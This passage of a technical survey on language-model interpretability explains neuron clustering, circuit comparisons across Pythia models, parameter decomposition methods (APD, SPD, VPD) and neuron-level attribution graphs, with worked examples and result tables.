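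To compare two neurons on one prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input lists, $A$, and of their output lists, $C$. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{2AC}{A+C}.$$

If two neurons respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions, $A$ might be 0.9 and $C$ might be −0.8. Once the negative value is set to zero, the harmonic mean is 0, while an ordinary mean would be 0.45. Using the harmonic mean therefore keeps neurons with opposing effects out of the same group, where they would partly cancel. ADAG averages the scores over the prompts whose graphs contain both neurons, then uses spectral clustering to divide the neurons into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

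Arora and colleagues tested the method on questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, the task in the Dallas example. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% under k-means, a standard clustering method. The groups were also much more even in size than those from k-means. But they were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and far apart, was only 0.19.

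Language models then wrote a description of each group and tested it by predicting the group's profile from the description. On eight groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin", the automatic descriptions of inputs did about as well as human ones, with average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779. The automatic descriptions of outputs did better than the human ones, with average correlations of 0.812 and 0.648. The same pipeline found groups of neurons in Llama that were responsible for a jailbreak eliciting harmful medical advice, and researchers could use these groups to steer the model.

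ADAG's averaging step ignores how many prompts two neurons share. Two neurons that appear together on a single prompt, with a similarity of 0.9, get the same score as two that are this similar on a hundred prompts. Two neurons that never appear in the same graph get a score of zero even if they do the same job in different contexts, so they can be grouped together only through other neurons that resemble both. Because ADAG removes negative similarities before averaging, it cannot distinguish neurons that sometimes oppose each other from neurons that are sometimes unrelated. The groups describe the neurons' roles on the chosen prompts, and a different set of prompts could group the same neurons differently.

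### Keeping the edges that recur

A connection that appears in every graph seems a good candidate for structure in the weights, but keeping only the intersection, the connections shared by all the graphs, can lose some that the model needs. Suppose a model has two interchangeable routes for one step of a task, and each graph includes only one of them. If three of five graphs include route A and the other two include route B, the intersection contains neither route. A majority vote keeps only route A, and the union keeps both.

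In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their circuits are coarser than attribution graphs because the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. Each circuit also comes from 1,050 prompts, so it already combines many inputs.

The main task was copying. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Three independent sets of prompts for each condition gave 15 circuits per model, or 75 in total.

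They extracted the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one at a time. It swaps the value a connection carries for the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the output probabilities stay close enough to the original model's, it removes the connection.

The table shows how much the circuits overlapped, measured as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. It also gives the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions, relative to the accuracy of complete circuits. The last column shows how much edges found in only one condition helped in the others.

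| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Relative accuracy of common edges | Benefit in other conditions, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

Word frequency affected which edges ACDC selected, since overlap was reliably lower between frequency bands than within them. But most of the variation appeared even when frequency stayed the same. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.385 means that each shares about 56% of its edges with the other, and an overlap of 0.366 means about 54%. Someone who compared just one circuit for rare words with one for common words could easily mistake this variation for evidence of two mechanisms.

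The circuits mostly worked on one another's inputs. In the largest model, average accuracy was 88% on a circuit's own condition and 86% on the others. But accuracy depended on the direction of transfer. Circuits from the two lower bands reached 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the two higher bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. That is plausible, but it means the smaller circuits could not fully replace the larger ones.

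The researchers also tested whether edges that ACDC had found in only one condition, such as prompts with rare words, helped mainly in that condition. They added these edges to the ones common to all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition where the edges were found and 73.3 points on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point.

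These condition-specific edges were also unstable, with around 90% appearing in only one of the three extractions for their condition. They added almost no accuracy once the circuit contained every edge found in at least three of the five conditions. Excluding the smallest model, whose results were too noisy, this majority set recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict intersection had lost. The pattern makes sense if the model has several sets of connections that can perform the same computation, and ACDC keeps a different set each time.

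Two other experiments make it less likely that the tests failed to detect different mechanisms. In one, which did not use the extracted circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position of one prompt into another prompt. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted vector at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

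The other experiment used small transformers that had learned different mechanisms for two rules, copying and answering from a memorised table. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated which rule to apply. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated extractions of the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The same procedure can therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms, but it might miss a subtler one in a pretrained model.

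A smaller study of subject-verb agreement again found different circuits that worked across frequency bands. The majority set kept nearly all the accuracy, but the strict intersection did much worse. However, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the difference between directions of transfer reversed in four of the five models.

These results weaken the common inferences that different edges show different mechanisms and that the edges shared by every graph are enough to perform the task. It is uncertain how far this applies to attribution graphs, because Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test features within components, and ACDC keeps or removes each connection for all token positions at once. Two conditions might therefore appear to share a connection while using it at different positions or for different features.

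### How the unit of comparison changes the answer

The same experiments show that a circuit's components can appear almost sufficient even when its connections are far from sufficient. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from each selected component, including connections that the circuit omits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all conditions this way, accuracy in the largest model was 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those connections.

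Sheng and Fu (2026) give another example in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They then compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one trained with 75% of its weights forced to zero.

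When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections between components, they found little overlap, sometimes close to what random selection would give. The overlap was much higher for the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but several heads could have equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

Ties can create agreement between models. Suppose the same 40 heads tie for the top score in both models. If the software takes the ten with the lowest numbers, it selects the same ten in both models, but only because of how the heads are numbered. If it chooses ten at random for each model, the two selections share 2.5 heads on average.

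Some claims were less sensitive to these choices. Sheng and Fu ranked differently trained models by the relative size of their circuits, and the rankings were consistent across repeated extractions of the most compact kind of circuit they studied. For two broader kinds, the rankings also agreed whether Sheng and Fu represented the query and key sides of attention together or separately.

They also found a structural difference that affected behaviour. Some of their tasks use one proof rule, such as proving "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q. Others combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from the same information. The circuits for combined tasks included components missing from the circuits for the corresponding single-rule tasks. In a sparse model that had undergone reinforcement learning, removing these extra components reduced accuracy on the combined tasks but largely preserved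 it on the simpler ones. Unlike the frequency-specific edges in Pythia, these components were specifically important for one set of tasks, and showing this required an intervention.

### Accurate local explanations that do not combine

The difficulties so far come from incomplete graphs or misleading comparisons between graphs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which every local explanation reproduces the output perfectly, yet the collection reveals nothing about how the model works. Each explanation uses parameter decomposition to list the parts of the weights that the model needs for a given input.

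The construction has a separate, invented part for every input. Each part is a set of weights chosen to produce the model's output on its own input without the other parts, and the explanation of that input includes only this part. One additional part, which no input needs, equals the real weights minus the sum of the invented parts.

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it computes $3x_1 + 5x_2$, so its weights are (3, 5). It outputs 8 on the input (1, 1) and 11 on (2, 1). We can invent a part (8, 0) that gives exactly the right output on the first input, and a part (0, 11) that does the same on the second. If we make the leftover, (3, 5) − (8, 11) = (−5, −6), a third part, the three add up to the real weights, and each explanation needs only one of them.

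The invented division is only a lookup table of inputs and outputs. It fits as well as a faithful division into (3, 0) and (0, 5), and it looks simpler because the faithful division needs both parts on both inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that someone could construct the lookup table's parts without examining the inside of the model, and that these parts would not generalise to new inputs.

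The invented parts add up to (8, 11), which gives 19 instead of 8 on the first input and 27 instead of 11 on the second. The real parts add up to (3, 5), which gives the right answer on both.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore impose a stricter condition. On any input, it must be possible to remove the unneeded parts in any combination, including only some of them, without changing the output much. Suppose that $S_1$ is the set of parts needed for input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set needed for $x_2$. Their union contains everything that either input needs, so the condition implies

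$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2),$$

where $f(x \mid S)$ is the output on $x$ when the model contains only the parts in $S$. If the condition holds, researchers can merge explanations of single inputs into an explanation of a task such as closing brackets, and then merge those into broader ones.

It is unclear how strictly to enforce this robustness. Bushnaq and colleagues' training includes a search for the most damaging combination, which can find cases where small amounts of interference from many unused parts add up and change the output, so demanding complete robustness could reject a good description. They suggest requiring robustness to the combinations people are likely to use in practice, and say it remains unclear whether their own division of a language model is robust enough for merging explanations. Their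 graphs for two similar sentences, about a princess and a prince, share many parts, but this alone does not show that the union of the graphs would produce both outputs.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting is a milder form of the same failure. When researchers train a larger dictionary of features, it often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, each for a particular context. This can improve both sparsity and reconstruction even if the model uses one general mechanism. At the extreme, a transcoder could become a lookup table, with a separate feature for every item in its training data.

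Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders of different sizes on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. As the transcoders grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion. Further checks indicated that the larger transcoders were splitting existing features instead of finding new ones.

Splitting affects every way of combining graphs. Suppose a model uses one connection from Texas to Austin in all contexts, but the dictionary has separate Texas features for lists of capitals, legal texts and French. Graphs of three prompts, one from each context, have no Texas edge in common, so their intersection omits the connection. Averaging the graphs gives each edge a third of its strength, and their union shows three connections instead of one. Clustering could fix this by merging the three features, but ADAG assigns no direct similarity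 to pairs of features that never appear in the same graph.

For parts of the weights, the condition on combinations also rules out this kind of splitting. Suppose a layer copies any vector in a two-dimensional plane. This takes two parts, one for each dimension. We could invent a part for every direction in the plane and say that each input needs only the part aligned with it. That halves the number of parts per input and still gives the right output. But if we also leave in the parts for directions 10 degrees to either side, all three write nearly the same vector, and the output is almost three times as large as it should be.

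The condition is less effective for transcoder features because each has its own activation threshold. A piece of a weight matrix acts on whatever activations reach it, so leaving an unneeded piece in the model can do damage. But a feature that has memorised one prompt is inactive on all others, so adding it to their explanations changes nothing. A transcoder that had memorised its training data could therefore pass a test that pools features from many graphs, provided all the prompts came from that data. On a new prompt, none of its memorised features would be active, and its reconstruction would fail.

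## Can the weights be divided into parts of which each input uses only a few?

A transcoder can memorise its training data because it is a separate network with its own features. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's existing weight matrices into parts. These parts are the same on every prompt, and deleting some of them leaves a network with the same architecture but different weights. If each input needs only a few parts, a list of those parts describes what the model did on that input in terms of its own weights.

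The usual part, called a subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix, the product $u v^{\top}$ of a column vector and a row vector. Multiplying an activation vector $x$ by this matrix gives $u\,(v \cdot x)$. In other words, the subcomponent reads how far $x$ points along $v$ and writes that amount along $u$. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

A matrix can be written as a sum like this in infinitely many ways. Singular value decomposition, the textbook method, uses perpendicular directions and no more terms than the matrix's rank. Parameter decomposition allows more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, because a matrix that works on features in superposition may perform more separate computations than it has dimensions.

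Bushnaq and colleagues use four requirements to choose among the possible sums. The parts have to add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. Those few have to produce the right output no matter which of the other parts are left in the model. Each part should also be simple, since otherwise the whole model could count as a single part.

### Attribution-based decomposition

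Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. Each APD part is a full set of weights for the model. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every part contributes to the output, then runs the model again with only the $k$ parts that have the highest estimates. Training adjusts the parts so that they sum to the original weights, each has a low rank, and the second run reproduces the original output.

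APD worked on small toy networks but had several faults, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tried to fix in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each part takes up as much memory as the whole model. Researchers have to choose $k$ in advance, although nobody knows how many parts a real model uses on each input. APD also found the right parts only within a narrow range of settings. The penalty that kept the parts' rank low also shrank them, to about 90% of their correct length in two of the toy networks.

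The gradients were also a problem, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and removing a part can be a large change. Suppose an attention head gives one token a score of 10 and the only other token a score of 0, so the first token receives 99.995% of the attention. Extrapolating from the gradient suggests that removing all 10 points would lower that share by about 0.05 percentage points, but the actual drop would be 50 points. A method that relies on gradients could therefore discard the part of the weights that produced the score.

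### Stochastic decomposition

In stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), each part is a rank-one subcomponent of a single matrix, which takes far less memory. SPD also replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed $k$ with a trained function that predicts each subcomponent's causal importance $g$ on each input. If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength, and if $g$ is 0, any amount of it should be removable.

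To train this function, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask,

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

where $r$ is a random number drawn separately for each subcomponent. At $g = 0$ the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, while at $g = 0.95$ it removes at most 5% of the subcomponent. The masked model has to produce nearly the same output as the original. A penalty pushes all the importance values towards zero, so a value should stay high only where removing the subcomponent would change the output.

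Random masks test many combinations of removals, which helps reveal subcomponents that cancel or back each other up. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that always removes all the unneeded parts together could discard the pair. Random masks nearly always remove unequal amounts of the two, which shifts the logit, so both have to count as important. If either of two subcomponents can produce the needed output alone, deleting one leaves the output unchanged but deleting both does not, so at least one needs a high importance.

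### Two toy networks with known parts

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the kind of network used to demonstrate superposition. This one compresses five features into two dimensions and then recovers them. Its matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, one per feature, and the columns point towards the corners of a pentagon.

We can work out the correct decomposition by hand. If only the third feature is present, with strength $x_3$, then $Wx$ is just $x_3$ times the third column, because the other columns multiply zeros. When the network recovers the features, the other columns affect only the outputs for absent features, which should be close to zero anyway. The correct decomposition therefore has five parts, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition could not find them, because $W$ has rank 2 and would be split into only two parts.

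SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five matched the columns of $W$, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and an average length 0.993 times the correct one. The other 15 shrank to almost nothing. A network with 40 features in 10 dimensions gave equally good results.

A harder version of the problem inserted a two-by-two identity matrix between compression and recovery. The network needs this matrix, which leaves the hidden vector unchanged, for every input. A transcoder could learn a feature for each of the five directions that the hidden vector takes, but SPD found only two subcomponents, which added up to the identity matrix. For $W$, it found the same five as before. APD had failed on this network.

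The requirements rule out a five-part answer for the identity matrix. A part that copies one direction $u$ of length 1 is $uu^{\top}$, and the five parts for the corners of a regular pentagon add up to 2.5 times the identity. Multiplying each part by 0.4 corrects the sum, but each then supplies only 40% of the output when its feature appears, and getting the exact output takes all five. Two parts are enough for every input, so the importance penalty favours a two-part answer.

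Another test used a network that computes 100 functions of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with only 50 neurons. SPD divided the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function and each spread over many neurons. For the matrix leading out of the neurons, it found 50 subcomponents that nearly always had to act together, so the matrix behaves as a single unit. APD had divided this second matrix into 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues believe APD was wrong because of a poorly chosen $k$, but they had been unsure of the right answer before running SPD, so the result for the second matrix is weaker evidence.

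SPD made a similar mistake when the importance penalty was too strong, dividing the outgoing matrix into about one part per function. But the importance values then fell far below 1 and the output became less accurate, so someone who did not know the correct division could still have noticed a problem. Results for deeper versions of this network also varied with the random seed.

### Adversarial decomposition

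Random masks were too weak a test for language models. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each change a logit by 0.1, half raising it and half lowering it. Random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.3, because most of the effects cancel. Deleting only the 50 that lower the logit raises it by 5, but random sampling would almost never find that combination.

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, searches for such combinations. It keeps SPD's masking rule but also adjusts the values of $r$ by gradient ascent to change the model's output as much as possible. Training then adjusts the parts and their importance values to make this change small.

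A search that could choose different values of $r$ for every input would be too strict, because it could exploit the slight noise from unused parts. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the same $r$ for a given subcomponent on every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. Noise that raises a logit in one text will often lower it in another, so sharing $r$ should mainly expose systematic faults. During training, they use a less compute-intensive search that carries its values of $r$ over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch.

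VPD also corrects a weakness in the rank-one requirement. Two unrelated jobs that write in the same direction fit into one subcomponent, because

$$u v_1^{\top} + u v_2^{\top} = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^{\top}.$$

If a subcomponent does two jobs and no input needs both, splitting it in two does not lower the importance penalty. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is important. With importance values of 1, a subcomponent that is important at 1,000 positions in a batch adds about 9,970 to this penalty, while two that are important at 500 positions each add about 8,970 in total.

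The full training objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

- the change in the output under the most damaging masks the search can find;
- the change in the output under random masks;
- the total importance of all subcomponents, which keeps the number needed per input low;
- the extra penalty on subcomponents that many inputs need;
- the squared difference between the original matrices and the sums of their subcomponents.

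The last term measures what the subcomponents fail to reproduce. VPD stores this remainder as an extra part for each matrix and fixes its importance at zero. The masks can then delete any amount of the remainder, which makes the method less likely to leave useful computation there.

### A four-layer language model in parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model on which they also trained transcoders. The model's training text came from the Pile, a large text collection. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but left out the embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were alive at the end, with an average importance above one in a million. An average token position used 205 of these live subcomponents, or 2.1%. The second layer used the fewest, about 19 of its 848 per position, and the last layer used the most, 92 of its 3,472.

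Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the second attention layer, for example, one subcomponent of the key matrix is important on the word "it" and another on newlines and the ends of texts. Every subcomponent of this layer's query and key matrices has weights in more than one attention head, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that the heads share computations.

To see how much of the model's ability these parts capture, the researchers measured its loss after removing different amounts. The last column in the table shows how much of its original training the model had completed when it first reached the same loss. All the decomposed versions leave out the remainder.

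| What stays in the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 shows that the subcomponents add up to almost exactly the original weights, but not that the division is sensible. The loss of 2.94 is more informative. It means that with about 205 subcomponents per position, the model predicts text as well as it did about 12% of the way through training. The supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore hold improvements that took the remaining 88% of training, although these lower the loss by only 0.23 nats.

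Bushnaq and colleagues report that training directly on reconstruction from only the needed subcomponents nearly closes that gap, making reconstruction almost perfect. They chose not to train this way because a decomposition can reconstruct well without matching the model's computation, as a lookup table with one part per input does.

### Robustness under attack

The adversarial search is a stricter test. The table shows how far the output probabilities move from the original model's when the search can remove any amount of the unneeded subcomponents. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

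| Search steps | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. If the original model predicted a token with certainty, a divergence of 0.83 would correspond to giving that token a probability of 44%, and a divergence of 25.26 to a probability of about one in 90 billion.

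After 160 steps, the search can find a combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal destroys the model's output. Noise from unused parts does not explain this result very well, since the search had to use the same values of $r$ for all 128 texts in the batch, each 512 tokens long. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

The adversarial training seems to help. An otherwise identical run without it had a higher loss, particularly when the masks removed most of the unneeded subcomponents.

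### Cost and sensitivity to settings

SPD used a separate, very small network to predict each subcomponent's importance. VPD uses a single eight-layer transformer that receives the activations entering all 24 matrices and predicts the importance of every subcomponent at every position. Its dimensions suggest that this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model VPD decomposes.

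Decomposition therefore takes a lot of compute. VPD's training covered about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the original language model. If we estimate compute by multiplying tokens by weights, training the importance network alone took about twice as much compute as training the language model. The adversarial search adds to that, because it runs the masked model several times on each batch. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger importance networks, and deeper ones may need more search steps. They suggest decomposing a model only with respect to a narrow set of inputs, which might take much less compute but would miss parts that those inputs don't use.

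VPD also needs tuning, which usually includes adjusting the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversarial search. SPD's importance penalty was much easier to tune than APD's $k$, but in VPD its strength is again one of the most sensitive settings. A weak penalty leaves too many subcomponents active at once, but if it is too strong, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the output poorly. The count of 205 subcomponents per position therefore depends partly on how the researchers balanced accuracy against sparsity.

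### Does the number of parts depend on the dictionary size?

When transcoders trained on this model are made larger, their features split into narrower ones. To check whether VPD does the same, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. In every run, including the original, about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, a stricter criterion than the one that gave 9,972. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed roughly constant, so the larger runs left capacity unused. This is good evidence that the number of parts VPD finds doesn't depend on how many are available.

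They also compared the directions in which the parts write. When they matched a transcoder of about 4,000 features per layer with one of about 32,000, 57.0% of the features in the smaller had more than one close match in the larger, which suggests splitting. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7%. This comparison is less convincing, because a part with no close match also counts as unsplit, and VPD runs do not match one another very closely.

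Repeating each method with different random seeds produces parts that match poorly between runs. The researchers measured this by comparing every part in one run with the most similar part in another and averaging the cosine similarities.

| Parts compared | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
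| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |

The VPD numbers are well above those for untrained subcomponents, which are 0.13 for either direction and 0.01 for whole subcomponents. They are also slightly better than those for transcoders that, like VPD, are trained on the model's final output. But transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce the activations at each layer, are much more consistent.

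Some of the disagreement may be harmless. For example, any pair of perpendicular directions gives two rank-one matrices that sum to the two-by-two identity matrix, so two runs could find different subcomponents that together do exactly the same thing. If this explained all of the disagreement, grouping subcomponents that act together should make the runs agree. The researchers grouped them with an algorithm that looks for the shortest overall description, but the similarity between groups was only 0.32. They had not tuned the grouping carefully, so this result isn't decisive.

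Bushnaq and colleagues also raise the possibility that a network has many equally faithful decompositions. Backups could cause this, since the masks would allow either of two interchangeable subcomponents to count as the important one. If so, the parts found in one run could still describe the weights accurately, but it would be a mistake to treat them as the model's only true mechanisms.

### Comparison with transcoders

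Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, and VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did at the same level of sparsity. There is no obvious fair way to count active units, because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers and VPD divides each MLP layer into two matrices. VPD did better under all three counting methods they tried, including one that counted active parameters.

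That lead is partly due to a difference in training. VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, which is close to what the comparison measures, whereas the transcoders were trained to reproduce activations layer by layer. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer led consistently.

The new comparison also required choosing whether each transcoder receives the original model's activations as input or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss when transcoders are tested on the kind of input they were trained on and when they are tested on the other kind.

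| Method | Test matches training | Test differs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under their own training conditions but fail badly under the others. They seem to have learned to compensate for one another's errors, or to depend on those errors being absent. Changing the conditions should have mattered little if they had simply learned what each MLP layer does. VPD gave similar results under both conditions and when the researchers replaced one layer at a time.

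Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this stability partly to the architecture, since a masked VPD model is the original network with some of its weights removed. They also note that VPD's training masks random subsets of the matrices, which covers conditions much like those in both tests. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the two conditions might also be more stable, but the comparison did not include one.

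They also tested how easy the units are to interpret by showing a language model several texts that activated a unit and one that did not, and asking it to identify the odd one out. VPD subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained the usual way and better than transcoders trained on the final output. However, the subcomponents did much worse when the test included positions where their importance was below 0.1. Leaving those positions out seems reasonable, because ignoring importance values that small raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

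### Decomposing gradients instead

Other methods look for parts of the weights without testing what happens when they are removed. One is local loss landscape decomposition, which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed in 2025. As Bushnaq and colleagues describe it, the method compares the network's output on each input with a baseline output and computes the gradient of the difference with respect to the weights. It then looks for low-rank directions in the space of all the weights such that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any one input.

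For example, in a model that computes $3x_1 + 5x_2$, the gradient of the output with respect to the two weights is $(x_1, x_2)$. If most inputs have only one nonzero entry, most gradients are multiples of $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, and these two directions correctly separate the weights. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always appear together in equal amounts, every gradient is a multiple of $(1, 1)$, which gives the method no basis for separating the weights. SPD and VPD would have no basis for separating them either, because the output would depend on both weights for every input.

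A related method by Matena and Raffel uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to small changes in the weights. They compute one matrix per input and factorise these matrices together into shared parts with non-negative coefficients.

Both methods avoid the search over masks, but they measure only the effects of small changes to the current weights. In the earlier example of an attention score of 10, a small change in the weights has almost no effect, while removing the score halves the attention. SPD and VPD can detect the effect of removal because they remove subcomponents completely as well as partially. This makes their test more relevant to anyone who wants to delete or edit part of a model.

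### Do such parts exist in larger models?

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. The toy networks show that this can be false for an individual matrix, since every input needs the whole identity matrix. With suitable settings, SPD correctly found no parts of that matrix that only some inputs use. This is encouraging because it suggests that applying SPD to a larger model could reveal that some of its matrices can't be divided.

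There is little evidence about such models so far. Besides the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories. Its parts were cleaner, but the range of text was much narrower. Other researchers had applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small but had not tested whether the resulting parts survived adversarial ablation.

Even in the 67-million-parameter model, "needed" and "unneeded" are simplifications. VPD pushes importance values towards one or the other, but subcomponents affect the output to different degrees. The researchers suggest replacing the importance values with a scale that shows which subcomponents to drop first as one accepts a less accurate description. Including more subcomponents would then give a more exact account of the computation. If inputs to a larger model use a few parts heavily and thousands of others slightly,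 the number of parts "in use" will depend mostly on the cutoff researchers choose.

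## What do attribution graphs built from parts of the weights show?

A decomposition lists the parts of a model's weights but doesn't show how those parts affect one another. An attribution graph can show this if its nodes are parts of the model instead of transcoder features. Researchers have built such graphs from subcomponents, which they have to train first, and from MLP neurons, which the model already has.

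### Neurons as nodes

A neuron is a definite piece of the weight matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta with gated MLPs, each neuron has one row in each of the two matrices that read from the residual stream, and one column in the matrix that writes back to it. Its activation on an input $x$ is

$$a_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(p_t \cdot x)\,(q_t \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z),$$

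where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the neuron's two rows and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A graph of neurons needs no transcoder, so it has no error nodes.

Many researchers believed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this belief on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated contribution, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activations. The score for a circuit $C$ is its faithfulness,

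$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should bring the score close to 0.

Earlier comparisons had mostly used the individual numbers in an MLP's output as the "neurons". Using the actual neurons, which come before the layer's last matrix, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest the circuits are smaller because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align computations with single neurons, whereas the output has no such preferred axes.

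With a better way of ranking neurons as well, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. The two Gemma models tested gave similar results.

These circuits are less self-contained than one might infer from the number 200, because the attention layers still run normally and every excluded neuron still contributes its average. The test also uses only one setting for the excluded neurons, so it can't show whether some other combination of removals would break the circuit.

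### How RelP assigns influence

The better ranking comes from a rule called RelP, which multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Before taking the gradient, RelP freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors, as the transcoder graphs do, and also freezes the factor $\sigma$ in each neuron at its value on the prompt. The only nonlinear step left is the multiplication of two readings inside each neuron.

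That multiplication would cause double counting. Suppose the two factors are 2 and 3, so the output is 6. The gradient with respect to the first factor is 3, so its contribution is 2 × 3 = 6, and the second factor's contribution is also 6. Together they add up to 12, twice the actual output, and the error would double again at every further MLP on the path. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each multiplication, which makes each contribution 3. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients, the method it replaced, used ten in these experiments.

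The same rule gives the edges. If an earlier neuron $s$ has activation $a_s$ and writes along the column $d_s$, its direct edge to a neuron $t$ at the same position is, leaving normalisation aside,

$$a_s \times \frac{\sigma_t}{2}\Big[(p_t \cdot d_s)(q_t \cdot x) + (q_t \cdot d_s)(p_t \cdot x)\Big].$$

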